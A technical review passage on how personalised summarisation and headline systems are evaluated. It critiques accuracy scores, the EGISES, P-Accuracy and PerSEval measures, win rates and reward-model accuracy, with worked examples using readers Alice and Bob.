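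Chatterjee and colleagues also applied PerAugy to OpenAI's summary ratings, using the raters' codes to build a history for each person. They counted a post as clicked if the rater gave one of its summaries a high enough mark, and the order of the posts was random. Encoders improved too, by 17 to 25% depending on the measure. But the raters were contractors who judged the posts they received, so a high mark probably reflects the summary more than the rater's interest in the subject.

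REPAIR leaves both the data and the encoder as they are. Chatterjee, Golhar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Is Lost*, start from the fact that an encoder computes a vector for every click before it compresses them all into one vector $z$, and that the individual vectors are still available. REPAIR compares each of them with $z$ along 128 learned patterns. It weights the differences by when the clicks happened, with separate treatment for older interests, recent ones and short bursts, and drops the weakest. The rest form a correction $\Delta$, and the repaired vector is

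$$\tilde z = z + g\odot m(z,\Delta)$$

where $m$ is a small network and $g$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the correction to add to each component. Training is supervised, using the article a reader clicked next or the headline a reader wrote.

In one test, encoders had to rank 500 articles to find the one a PENS reader clicked next. The score is the average of 1 divided by the right article's position, multiplied by 100, so a random order would get about 1.4. NAML and EBNR, two encoders often used with the PENS framework, scored 1.3 and 2.7. Adding REPAIR, with no other change, raised their scores to 5.2 and 4.1. Both did far better on another news dataset, so the low scores may have more to do with this test than with the encoders. Even so, a vector that barely predicts what Alice will read gives a headline generator little information about her.

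Chatterjee and colleagues then used the repaired vectors to generate headlines. The table shows how much each score changed when REPAIR was added. Two of the rows are the group's own generators, IMPerSumm and Walk2Pers, both from 2026, which take a reader's past interactions as input. The other two are general-purpose language models with 32 billion parameters. ROUGE-L and METEOR measure how close a headline is to the reference headline. The last two columns are versions of PerSEval, which compares how much headlines differ between readers with how much the readers' wishes differ.

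| Generator | ROUGE-L | METEOR | PerSEval, first version | PerSEval, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPerSumm | −2.7% | +4.8% | +20.8% | +25.2% |
| Walk2Pers | +6.6% | +13.4% | +13.3% | +15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | +53.2% | +45.5% | +9.3% | +5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | +41.6% | +47.6% | +31.5% | +12.6% |

With IMPerSumm, personalisation rose by up to 25% while ROUGE and METEOR changed little. With the DeepSeek model, the headlines came much closer to the references, but personalisation improved only slightly. The repaired vector was an unfamiliar kind of input for both language models, and part of their large gain in ROUGE may come from learning what a PENS headline looks like. These are single results without a margin of error, and no readers judged the headlines.

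REPAIR adds about 40% to prediction time and can recover only what the encoder received. If the software gives the encoder only Alice's most recent clicks, REPAIR cannot recover an interest she showed last year.

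## Why can accuracy scores not show whether summaries are personalised?

Researchers tested most of these summarisers with ROUGE or a similar measure of accuracy. If each reader has written a reference summary, a more personalised system will often get a higher score, but a system that treats all readers alike can get the same score.

### An example with eight facts

Suppose Alice wants to know only about civilians and Bob only about battles. An article contains four facts about civilians, four about battles, and others that are irrelevant to both readers. System G gives both readers the same generic summary, with two civilian facts and two battle facts. System P gives Alice two civilian facts and two irrelevant ones, and gives Bob two battle facts and two different irrelevant ones.

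Precision is the share of a summary's facts that the reader wanted, and recall is the share of the wanted facts that the summary contains. Both are 2 out of 4 for each reader and each system. F1, the usual way of combining them, is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ here is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is 0.5 in every case.

| System | Alice's summary | Bob's summary | F1 for each reader | F1 if they exchange summaries |
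|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 civilian, 2 battle | The same | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P | 2 civilian, 2 irrelevant | 2 battle, 2 other irrelevant | 0.50 | 0 |
| U | All 8 | The same | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Alice has no reason to prefer P to G, because each gives her two things she wanted to know and two she didn't. But only P distinguishes between her and Bob, as the swap test in the last column shows. That test needs a second round of scoring, which ordinary accuracy results don't include.

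System U gives both readers all eight facts. It is no more personalised than G, yet it has a higher F1 than P. Dasgupta and colleagues use a summary of this kind to argue that accuracy is misleading. They write that it would be 100% accurate by measures based on recall or on F-scores, but this is true only of recall, since the unwanted facts halve the precision. Even so, a developer who chose between P and U by F1 would choose U, although it ignores the reader.

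Vansh, Rank and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a more realistic case. A summary mainly about battles may mention displaced civilians in passing, which is enough to score fairly well against Alice's reference. She then has to search the summary for the part she cares about. If the system writes only a headline, she may never open the article.

### Rotating a summary around its reference

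Vansh and colleagues support their claim with a geometric argument. Let $a$ and $b$ be the summaries that Alice and Bob want, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ the ones they receive. Let $d$ be a distance between texts, so that $d(s_A,a)$ is the error in Alice's summary. Accuracy depends only on the two errors, $d(s_A,a)$ and $d(s_B,b)$, while responsiveness depends on how the distance between the summaries they receive, $d(s_A,s_B)$, compares with the distance between the ones they want, $d(a,b)$.

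If the texts are points on a sheet of paper, $s_A$ can move in a circle around $a$, and $s_B$ in a circle around $b$, without changing the errors or the accuracy. The distance between the two summaries does change. If the references are 10 units apart and each error is 5, the summaries can meet halfway between the references or be as much as 20 units apart. Two systems can therefore have the same accuracy and very different responsiveness.

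The argument is only a sketch. It assumes that every point on the circle corresponds to a possible summary, but changing a word in a real text usually changes the error by some fixed amount, so there may be no other summary with exactly the same error. This matters little, because one pair of systems with equal accuracy and different responsiveness is enough to prove the point, and G and P are such a pair.

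A more important limitation is that smaller errors leave less room to rotate the summaries. If both errors are zero, each reader has exactly the summary they wanted and there is nothing to rotate. If each error is 4 instead of 5, the summaries must be between 2 and 18 units apart, so they can no longer be identical. Vansh and colleagues' argument therefore shows only that accuracy does not determine responsiveness unless it is high enough, which is weaker than their claim that personalisation is independent of accuracy.

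### How accurate is accurate enough?

The limit follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. If a system gives both readers the same summary $s$, then

$$\frac{d(s,a)+d(s,b)}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{d(a,b)}{2}$$

The average error of a single summary is at least half the distance between the references. A system whose average error is below this floor must have given Alice and Bob different summaries, and those summaries suit them better on average than any shared one could. More generally,

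$$d(s_A,s_B)\;\ge\;d(a,b)-d(s_A,a)-d(s_B,b)$$

so the further the errors fall below the floor, the more the summaries must differ.

In the example, we can measure the distance between two texts by counting the facts that appear in only one of them. The two references are 8 apart, so the floor for a shared summary is 4. G, P and U each have an error of exactly 4 for both readers. A system that gave each reader three wanted facts and one irrelevant one would have an error of 2 for each, which no shared summary could achieve for both. That system's two summaries would have to differ by at least four facts.

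For any number of readers, the same reasoning shows that the average error of a shared summary is at least half the average distance between pairs of references. This minimum also applies to the expected error of a policy that picks its words at random, unless the policy has information about who is reading. With enough articles, an average error clearly below this minimum is therefore good evidence of personalisation.

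This is useful only if each reader has a separate reference. Most summarisation datasets, including the TL;DR data of Reddit posts, have one reference per document. The distance between the readers' references and the floor are then both zero, so no accuracy score can prove that a system distinguishes between readers. Scoring against such a dataset may even penalise personalisation, as SumRecom's reward could.

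The distance must also obey the triangle inequality, but ROUGE does not provide a distance that does. ROUGE scores are usually converted to distances by subtracting them from 1. In the example, the references share no facts, so their distance is 1 by this method and the floor should be 0.5. But system U gives both readers the same summary and has an F1 of 0.67 for each, so its average error is 0.33. ROUGE F-scores work in the same way, with words in place of facts. A long summary that covers everybody's interests can therefore have an error below the supposed floor without any personalisation.

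Several studies that rely on these distances overlook this. Dasgupta and colleagues assume the triangle inequality, then use ROUGE and BLEU scores as distances. BLEU, which is based on precision, can even change when the two texts are swapped. Chatterjee and colleagues still use 1 minus a ROUGE score in REPAIR. Vansh and colleagues assume a true distance for their proof but measure with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the frequencies of words in two texts and can also violate the triangle inequality. Two texts with no words in common have a divergence of 1, but a text that mixes them equally can have a divergence of only 0.31 from each. Taking the square root of the divergence would satisfy the inequality.

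For a measure such as F1, we can instead work out the best score that any shared summary could get. In the example, it is 0.67, or 0.5 if summaries may contain only four facts. A system that scores higher must distinguish between readers. Finding this maximum for real articles would mean searching for the best compromise summary of each article.

Current systems are probably too inaccurate for this to help. If the largest possible distance is 1, the floor can never be above 0.5. The headline generators tested against the PENS students' own headlines scored between 26 and 32 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, so their average errors were about 0.7. Even if ROUGE gave a true distance, these scores would be consistent with giving every reader the same headline. Part of the error comes from wording, since two people who want the same content rarely write the same headline.

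### Ten models on the PENS data

Vansh and colleagues also compared accuracy and responsiveness in ten models, using the PENS test set. They measured responsiveness with EGISES, which compares the differences between a model's summaries with the differences between the readers' references. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A score near 1 usually means that the model writes nearly the same headline for readers who want different ones.

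Five of the models were versions of the PENS framework. They differed in their encoder (NAML, NRMS or EBNR) and in whether the reader's vector set the generator's starting state or influenced its attention. The other five were general summarisers with no input for the reader. To make these respond to individual readers, Vansh and colleagues added each reader's reference headline to the article as its title.

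The table gives each model's EGISES score and its rank on four measures of accuracy, where 1 is the most accurate. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and ROUGE-SU4 counts shared pairs of words, even when the words are a short distance apart.

| Model | EGISES | ROUGE-L rank | ROUGE-SU4 rank | BLEU rank | METEOR rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird-Pegasus, with reference as title | 0.429 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
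| SimCLS, with reference as title | 0.557 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| BRIO, with reference as title | 0.661 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| ProphetNet, with reference as title | 0.866 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| T5, with reference as title | 0.882 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| PENS, NAML, starting state | 0.899 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| PENS, NRMS, starting state | 0.916 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| PENS, EBNR, starting state | 0.953 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
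| PENS, EBNR, attention | 0.995 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| PENS, NRMS, attention | 0.997 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

All five general summarisers did better on EGISES than all five PENS models, which were built for personalisation. The comparison is unfair because the general summarisers had the answer in their input, while the PENS models had to infer it from clicks. A model that copies the title gives each reader a different headline that matches their reference, without having learned anything about them. The more informative results are that T5 scored 0.88 even with the answer in its input, and that two of the PENS models hardly responded to the reader.

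A lower EGISES score is better, so a negative correlation between EGISES and accuracy means that the more accurate models were also more responsive. The published table seems to have its Spearman and Kendall rows swapped, because recalculating Spearman's correlation from the ranks above gives the values in the row labelled Kendall. The next table reverses the signs, so that a positive number means that accuracy and responsiveness went together. Its last two columns give Spearman's correlation separately for each group of five models.

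| Accuracy measure | Pearson, all ten | Spearman, all ten | Spearman, general models | Spearman, PENS models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.31 | −0.18 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| BLEU | −0.13 | −0.30 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| METEOR | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

On these data, models that were more accurate by METEOR and ROUGE-SU4 were clearly more responsive, and correlations this strong would be unusual by chance, even with only ten models. Accuracy by the other two measures was no guide to responsiveness. Vansh and colleagues rightly call the correlations inconsistent, but they also take them as evidence that personalisation and accuracy are unrelated, and the METEOR and ROUGE-SU4 results count against that.

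Separating the general models from the PENS models suggests why. Among the general models, accuracy and responsiveness went together on all four measures, as we would expect if both depended on how much of the title a model copied. Among the PENS models, which had no access to the answer, the relationship was weak or negative. By METEOR, the most accurate PENS model was the least responsive. Five models are too few to establish that accuracy and responsiveness conflict, but METEOR's high overall correlation comes mainly from the gap between the two groups, and would have misled anyone who used METEOR to choose among the models designed to personalise.

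### Measures of meaning and AI judges

ROUGE counts shared words, so a measure that considers meaning might do better. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) tested many such measures on summaries of scientific papers. These included BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors in a language model, and judgements by the language models Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Prometheus-7B.

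One set of tests measured how scores moved when 50 summaries from each of four collections were changed. Adding sentences from unrelated papers lowered the ROUGE-1 score at every step, giving a rank correlation of −1.0. Rewriting a summary for a different audience, such as journalists or undergraduates, gave a correlation of only −0.4 for both ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. The judge model, Prometheus-7B, tended to give the rewritten versions higher marks for fluency, informativeness and overall quality. The correlations for the rewrites are rough, because there were only three rewrites and the audiences have no natural order. A judge might also be right to give a clearer text a higher mark for fluency, whoever the text is for.

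In a second test, twenty volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, described their background and asked questions from their own work. For each of 140 questions, the system retrieved ten paper abstracts and produced four summaries, and the volunteer picked a favourite in a small knockout tournament. Cachola and colleagues then checked how well each measure agreed with the volunteers' choices, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ROUGE-1 scored 0.08 and BERTScore −0.03. The best measure, which checks whether a summary contains the answers to questions about the source, scored 0.17. Two measures that used a language model and the volunteer's background scored between −0.15 and −0.09.

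The test put ROUGE at a disadvantage because the volunteers had not written reference summaries. Cachola and colleagues used the titles of the ten papers instead, which contain little information about what a particular nurse or student wanted. Stronger language models would probably also judge better than these two. But few real readers will ever write a reference summary, so a developer would have to evaluate a summariser under similar conditions.

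### Average ratings

Policies trained on human ratings are usually evaluated with a different kind of evidence. Besides the comparisons described earlier, people rated summaries by the 2020 policies from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, 32 people rated 7,713 summaries that 13 policies had written of TL;DR posts.

Human ratings don't need a reference, but their average, like F1, can't show whether summaries are personalised. If readers rate a summary by how many wanted facts it contains, G and P get the same average. An average of 5 can mean that everybody gave a 5, or that half the readers gave a 7 and the other half a 3. Breaking the average down by rater would show who was satisfied, but it still could not show personalisation in this case, because each policy wrote its summaries without knowing who would rate them. If Alice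 gives a summary a 7 and Bob gives it a 3, the difference comes from the readers.

Dasgupta and colleagues note that raters did not always rate the human-written references highest, and see this as a clear sign that what matters in a text is subjective. It could equally mean that some of the references were poor.

### Win rates

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one system's summaries to another's. In the earlier example, where 60% of readers are like Bob, a system that always wrote about battles would win 58% of comparisons with one that always wrote about civilians. This would look like a modest success, but readers like Alice would prefer the summaries about civilians nine times out of ten.

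The volunteers in Cachola and colleagues' study judged summaries for their own use, so their choices are better evidence than most. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, each wrote one summary with the volunteer's background in the prompt and one without it. In comparisons between a personalised and a generic summary, the volunteers preferred the personalised one 63% of the time in the final round of the tournament. In the first round, they preferred it 62% of the time in one half but only 47% in the other.

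Much of this variation came from the models. The volunteers strongly preferred DeepSeek's summaries to Llama's, whether or not they were personalised. Cachola and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the language model from that of personalisation. For the final round, its estimates imply these win rates:

| Personalised summary by | Generic summary by | Estimated win rate of the personalised summary |
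|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 65% |
| DeepSeek | Llama | 76% |
| Llama | Llama | 58% |
| Llama | DeepSeek | 45% |

Personalisation can appear to be a large success or a slight failure depending on which models wrote the summaries, even with the same readers and the same kind of profile. The fairest figure for DeepSeek is the 65% against its own generic summaries, but the plausible range is from just over 50% to 77%.

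Even a precise 65% would not show why the volunteers preferred those summaries. Mentioning a reader's profession in the prompt might lead a model to write more specific summaries that most people would like. The larger 2020 policy had no information about the reader and also won about 65% of its comparisons, though those were against human-written references. Only a comparison with text adapted to somebody else, as in the PReF study, could show how much of the preference was due to personalisation.

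### Reward-model accuracy

Reward-model accuracy has a ceiling similar to the one for F1. In the example with 60% of readers like Bob, a model without information about who is judging can be right at most 58% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that has it. A model with 75% accuracy would therefore have to be using information about the reader.

The ceiling is uncertain for real data, and the earlier estimate for one set of TL;DR comparisons ranged from 71% to 82%. *LoRe* scored below that range on other TL;DR comparisons, so its accuracy alone would not have shown that it learned anything about individual raters. The evidence that it did is that it scored higher than a pooled model on the same data.

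Even on a benchmark of personal preferences, a high score does not show that a model personalises. A reward model reached 76% on the one built by Ma and colleagues without any information about the person. They trained two simple classifiers to check whether writing style revealed the answer. One used only the frequencies of 150 common words such as "the" and "of", and the other used features such as sentence length and punctuation. These classifiers were right in 61 to 65% of cases.

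Ma and colleagues conclude that style is not a reliable shortcut, partly because paraphrasing all the answers with a language model changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most about two percentage points. But on every subject, the better of two style classifiers was more accurate than three of the five personalised reward models, even when those models used the person's profile and an eight-billion-parameter language model. The comparison favours the classifiers, which were trained on the benchmark's own answers while the reward models were trained on other data. Still, 60% accuracy on this benchmark is not evidence that a reward model has learned what the person wants.

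Pooled accuracy can also rank reward models in the wrong order. Suppose that everyone prefers the same summary in 80% of comparisons, and that the other 20% divide readers as in the example. A pooled model that gets all the easy comparisons right has an accuracy of $0.8+0.2\times0.58$, or about 92%. A model that predicts each reader's taste, but is right on only 90% of both the easy and the divided comparisons, has an accuracy of $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.9$, or 90%. The pooled model scores higher, although it can't help decide when Alice and Bob should get different summaries. Reporting accuracy separately for the comparisons that divide readers would show that the pooled model gets 58% of them right and the other model 90%.

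Like Zhu and colleagues' experiment, *R-Align* (2026) shows that reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. Its two reward models scored within one percentage point of each other on three standard benchmarks. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose steadily with both, but with one of them the policy's average performance on general questions, science, programming and following instructions collapsed. These tests measured general ability, where all users want much the same thing. If accuracy scores can fail to reveal a problem that affects everyone, a problem that affects only readers like Alice could be even easier to miss.

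## What do measures of personalisation show, and how far can they be trusted?

A measure of personalisation has to compare what a system writes for different readers of the same document. Vansh and colleagues compared ten models on one such measure, EGISES. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that EGISES captures only responsiveness, and they designed PerSEval to account for accuracy as well. They also applied PerSEval to OpenAI's 2020 policies, a rare attempt to measure personalisation in policies trained on human ratings.

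### Comparing differences with differences

Let $a_j$ be the summary that reader $j$ wants of an article $x$, $s_j$ the one that the reader gets, and $d$ a distance between texts that runs from 0 to 1. For every other reader $k$ of the same article, DEGRESS (degree of responsiveness) compares two quantities:

$$X_{jk}=p_{jk}\,d(a_j,a_k),\qquad Y_{jk}=q_{jk}\,d(s_j,s_k)$$

$X$ measures how far apart the two readers' wishes are, and $Y$ how far apart their summaries are. The weights $p$ and $q$ favour pairs of texts that are far apart compared with their distance from the article. Reader $j$'s score is the average, over the $n$ other readers, of the smaller quantity divided by the larger:

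$$\mathrm{DEGRESS}_j=\frac1n\sum_{k}\frac{\min(X_{jk},Y_{jk})+\epsilon}{\max(X_{jk},Y_{jk})+\epsilon}$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A system's DEGRESS is the average over readers and articles, and EGISES is 1 minus DEGRESS. The published formula also compares each reader with themselves, which would add 1 to every sum. Some models have EGISES scores of 0.99, which would be impossible with those added 1s, so the software presumably leaves out the self-comparisons.

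With two readers the weights drop out, and DEGRESS is the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two distances, one between the readers' references and one between their summaries. If Alice's and Bob's references are 0.4 apart, summaries that are 0.2 apart score 0.5. Summaries that are 0.8 apart also score 0.5, because exaggerating a difference lowers the score as much as understating it by the same factor. If the references are identical and the summaries are too, the ratio is $\epsilon/\epsilon$, and the system scores 1.

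The formula never compares $s_j$ with $a_j$. A system would get the same score if it always sent Alice's summary to Bob and Bob's to Alice. In Dasgupta and colleagues' example, one of them gets a summary about the Israeli prime minister and the other gets one about protests. The summaries differ from each other as much as the readers' wishes do, but neither reader gets anything they wanted.

### P-Accuracy

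Vansh and colleagues had already proposed a way to combine the two qualities. P-Accuracy starts from an accuracy score $A$ and subtracts a penalty for poor responsiveness:

$$\text{P-Accuracy}=A-\alpha\,f(\beta\cdot\mathrm{EGISES})$$

Here $f$ is an S-shaped function, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the penalty. Dasgupta and colleagues find three faults in this measure. One is that very different models can have the same score. Suppose $f$ is the standard function $\sigma$ used in the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$. A perfectly responsive model with an accuracy of 0.60 then scores 0.35, and so does a model that ignores its readers but has an accuracy of 0.72. Going from the worst possible responsiveness to the best affects the score less than 0.12 points of accuracy.

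Another fault is that the score can be negative, as it is for a model with an accuracy of 0.35 and an EGISES of 0.9. The third fault is less convincing. Dasgupta and colleagues describe two models with an accuracy of zero, where the more responsive model gets the lower score. That would require the penalty to shrink as responsiveness gets worse, but their example of a negative score requires it to grow.

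Their published P-Accuracy scores are also hard to interpret. Removing the penalty from the ROUGE-L version gives the PENS headline generators accuracies of about 0.74, although such models score below 0.3 elsewhere. It also ranks the ten models in almost the reverse of the order that Vansh and colleagues found. The calculation may have used distances instead of accuracies.

### PerSEval and its two penalties

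PerSEval starts from responsiveness and treats accuracy only as a possible reason to lower the score. Dasgupta and colleagues multiply each reader's DEGRESS by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{PerSEval}_j=\mathrm{DEGRESS}_j\times\left(1-\frac{1}{1+10^{\alpha}\exp\!\big(-10^{\beta}(D+C_j)\big)}\right)$$

$D$ is the accuracy-drop penalty. It depends on $d^*$, the error in the most accurate of the summaries that the system wrote of this article:

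$$D=\frac{1}{1+10^{\gamma}\exp\!\Big(-10\,\dfrac{d^*}{1-d^*+\epsilon}\Big)}$$

$C_j$ is the accuracy-inconsistency penalty, for a system that serves one reader well and others badly. It compares reader $j$'s error with the best error and the average error $\bar d$:

$$C_j=\frac{1}{1+10^{\gamma}\exp\!\Big(-10\,\dfrac{d(s_j,a_j)-d^*}{\bar d-d^*+\epsilon}\Big)}$$

In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 3, $\beta$ is 1.7 and $\gamma$ is 4.

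The earlier article, with four facts about civilians for Alice and four about battles for Bob, can illustrate this. Each summary has room for four facts, and the distance between two texts is the number of facts that appear in only one of them divided by the number that appear in at least one. The table compares three systems, with a simplified score, DEGRESS × (1 − average error), next to the full PerSEval.

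| System | Each reader gets | Error | DEGRESS | Simplified score | PerSEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2 civilian facts, 2 battle facts | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised | 3 wanted facts, 1 irrelevant fact | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Different but irrelevant | 4 irrelevant facts, none shared with the other reader | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are low for the system whose summaries merely differ between readers. But PerSEval's accuracy-drop penalty is so steep that the score would fall from 0.96 to 0.002 if both errors rose from 0.40 to 0.45. A system that gave each reader two wanted facts and two irrelevant ones would have a simplified score of 0.33 but a PerSEval of zero, the same PerSEval as the system that gave them nothing they wanted. The headline generators trained on PENS usually have errors of about 0.7 by ROUGE, so their small PerSEval scores probably come mostly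 from the few articles where one headline happened to be close to its reference.

A worse fault is that the inconsistency penalty can lower a system's score when one reader gets a better summary. Suppose the personalised system improves, so that Alice gets all four facts she wanted while Bob's summary stays the same. The best error is now 0, the average is 0.2 and Bob's is still 0.4. Bob's error is twice as far from the best as the average is, so $C$ is almost 1 for him and his score drops to zero. The system's PerSEval falls from 0.96 to 0.50.

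With two readers, that ratio is 2 whenever their errors differ, even if the errors are 0.10 and 0.11. With more readers, the one with the largest error loses almost all of their score unless all the errors are equal. A lower $\beta$ would reduce the loss, but with $\beta=1$, the smallest value allowed, Bob would still keep only about 4% of his score.

Researchers still use the measure. In October 2026, Chatterjee and colleagues reported it for REPAIR, and *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* set out the same penalties.

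The penalties made little difference to the ranking of the ten models. The rank correlation between EGISES and PerSEval was between 0.85 and 0.997, depending on the distance used. Under both measures, the five general summarisers ranked above the five built for personalisation. *Selection, Not Salience* (2026), a study of personalised highlighting, cites this pattern as a sign that personal models are weaker than they look. The pattern is poor evidence because the general summarisers were given the answers in their input.

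### PerSEval and OpenAI's policies

To score OpenAI's policies, Dasgupta and colleagues needed a reference summary from each reader and a separate summary for each reader. But the policies had produced only one summary per document, and the raters had only marked it from 1 to 7, so the researchers constructed both kinds of text from the ratings.

A rater's reference consists of the $k$ summaries of the document, by any policy, that the rater marked above 6, joined end to end. To make a policy's "personal" summary for a rater, the researchers repeated the policy's only summary $k+(7-r)$ times, where $r$ is the rater's mark for that summary. The repetition is meant to lower the score of a summary the rater disliked, since the extra copies match nothing in the reference.

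Suppose that a policy wrote summary S of an article and another policy wrote summary T, and that four people rated both.

| Rater | Mark for S | Mark for T | The rater's reference | The policy's summary "for" the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7 | 5 | S | S |
| Bob | 7 | 6 | S | S |
| Carol | 7 | 7 | S and T | S twice |
| Dan | 4 | 7 | T | S four times |

If Alice and Bob had been the article's only raters, the policy would get an almost perfect PerSEval score, because their references are identical, as are their summaries, and every error is zero. But the policy wrote one text for everyone, which both raters happened to like. When versions differ, as Carol's and Dan's do, the difference comes from marks they gave after the policy had finished writing.

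This explains the high results. The best policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 0.943 with ROUGE-L on 27 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, and 0.719 on 57 Reddit posts from TL;DR. The best PENS model scored 0.018 on its own dataset. Taken literally, these scores would mean that a policy with no information about its readers is about 50 times as personalised as a model designed to use their reading histories.

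Dasgupta and colleagues attribute the top scores to versions that were highly rated and very similar to the references. If an article has only a few raters, a score near 0.94 is hard to reach unless their errors are equal, and the simplest explanation for equal errors is that the versions and references match exactly. A policy does well on this test if many raters give it a 7 and give few other summaries a 7. The smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained in the same way scored 0.617 on the news articles, as we would expect if the test mainly measures general approval.

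The researchers warn that the method is indirect, is not equivalent to the PENS test and provides only a baseline. So the result should not count as evidence that these policies remember what individual readers want.

### Why the human check gave opposite answers

Dasgupta and colleagues then used the ratings again to check these scores against human judgement. With ROUGE-L, PerSEval's Pearson correlation with the human version was 0.90 on the news articles and −0.89 on the Reddit posts.

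Each dataset had only four policies, three of which were shared between the datasets. Four pairs of unrelated scores would produce a Pearson correlation of at least 0.89, positive or negative, about 11% of the time. The rank correlations were 0.80 and −0.80, and two unrelated rankings of four items would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, a third of the time.

A deeper problem with the human version was how it measured distance. It took the distance between two raters' summaries to be the difference between the marks they gave, and the distance between their references to be the difference between the average marks of the summaries in them. But a summary entered a reference only if its mark was above 6. If raters gave whole marks, every summary in every reference had a 7, so the distance between any two references was zero. The human version then gave its top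 score for responsiveness only when two raters had given the policy's summary the same mark. It therefore rewarded agreement among raters, which a measure of personalisation should not do.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that differences in ratings cannot replace direct judgements of how similar two summaries are, and that the OpenAI data are unsuitable for validating such a measure.

### What 169 students judged

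The main validation of PerSEval used such direct judgements. Dasgupta and colleagues showed 169 graduate students six pairs of texts about a PENS article. One pair contained the reference headlines of two readers, and the other five contained what five of the models had written for the same two readers. The students did not know which pair was which, and rated how similar the two texts in each pair were on a scale from 1 to 6.

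These ratings replaced the distances in DEGRESS, so the survey is a reasonable check on whether the automatic distances resemble human ones. It did not test whether any headline suited its reader, because the students saw no reading histories and nobody asked them which headline a given person would want. The accuracy penalty in the "human" score came from automatic measures such as ROUGE, so the survey did not check the part of PerSEval that is supposed to turn responsiveness into personalisation.

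The agreement also depended heavily on the choice of distance. The best version used InfoLM, which compares the words that a language model predicts at each position in the two texts. In the results that the researchers highlight, it had a Pearson correlation of up to 0.79 with the human score and a rank correlation of up to 0.68. When both scores used ROUGE-L, the correlations were 0.23 and −0.25. In one combination, the Pearson correlation was 0.98 but the rank correlation was −0.10. BigBird-Pegasus scored 0.168 on that version of PerSEval and the other nine models scored below 0.02, so one model produced nearly all of the apparent agreement.

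The researchers chose $\beta=1.7$ by trying 11 values and keeping the one that agreed best with the students on these same ten models, so a fair test would need new models. The ranking stayed the same when they used random samples as small as a fifth of the data, which shows that the measure is consistent but doesn't show that it is correct.

### Does more information about the reader help?

EGISES can still be useful for comparing a model with itself under different conditions. In *Are Large Language Models In-Context Personalized Summarizers?*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2024) used a procedure they call iCOPERNICUS, which gives language models increasingly rich information about PENS readers and checks whether responsiveness rises. The simplest prompt contained a reader's history. Others added two headlines the reader had written, or used them in place of the history. The richest gave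 the histories and headlines of two readers with different tastes.

One study tested 17 versions of openly available models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Fifteen became less responsive in at least one of the main comparisons. Replacing the history with example headlines helped 10 models and made 7 worse. Adding a second reader's profile to a prompt that already had both history and examples helped 3 and made 14 worse. Most of the average changes were between 1.6% and 4.1%.

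The two models that passed were Orca 2 7B and Zephyr 7B β. Only Orca improved in every comparison that Patel and colleagues list. Judging by the published scores, Zephyr became slightly less responsive when a reading history was added to the examples, with its EGISES rising from 0.359 to 0.369. A version of Tulu 2 had the best overall score, an EGISES of 0.325, but it achieved this with the simplest prompt and failed all five of the main comparisons. A developer choosing by EGISES alone would have picked a model that made poor use of further information.

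However, the richer prompts left less room for the article, because they included more information about readers within the same total length. The simplest prompt had space for 2,500 tokens of the article and the richest for only 1,100. Patel and colleagues argue that length does not explain the decline in some models because others improved anyway, but it could still account for part of it.

Another problem is that the models sampled their words, so EGISES would count random differences between summaries as responsiveness. As a check, the researchers replaced one of the two profiles in the prompt with a random one for three of the models. The decline grew by about 2% or less. They take this as confirmation of the test, but the change is surprisingly small. EGISES doesn't show whether these models were ignoring the profiles or were responding to the random profile with summaries that were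 just as different but less suitable.

A survey of 339 people confirmed the decline with the richest prompt for two of the three models, but it too measured only how similar pairs of summaries were. All the models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about what today's assistants do with a reading history.

### Matching summaries to people

A better test would check whether each summary fits the person it was written for. *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2025) does this with a method called AuthorMap. A system summarises the same set of news articles or book reviews for two people. A language model is then given both summaries and several texts by one of the two people, and picks the summary meant for that person. It answers four times, once for each person with the summaries in each order, and judges style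 and choice of content separately. AuthorMap measures how often most of the four answers are right.

If a system's summaries don't depend on who they are for, the judge is as likely to match them to readers the wrong way round as the right way, so the expected score is no higher than 50%. The next table gives results for news summaries written by a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Factuality is the percentage of claims in a summary that the source articles support.

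| Text | Matched by style | Matched by content | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that the two people really wrote | 76.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Summaries with the person's earlier articles in the prompt | 53.4% | 49.6% | 98.0% |
| ComPSum, Li and Chaturvedi's method | 59.8% | 53.9% | 98.0% |
| Rehearsal, an earlier method | 99.4% | 99.5% | 23.2% |

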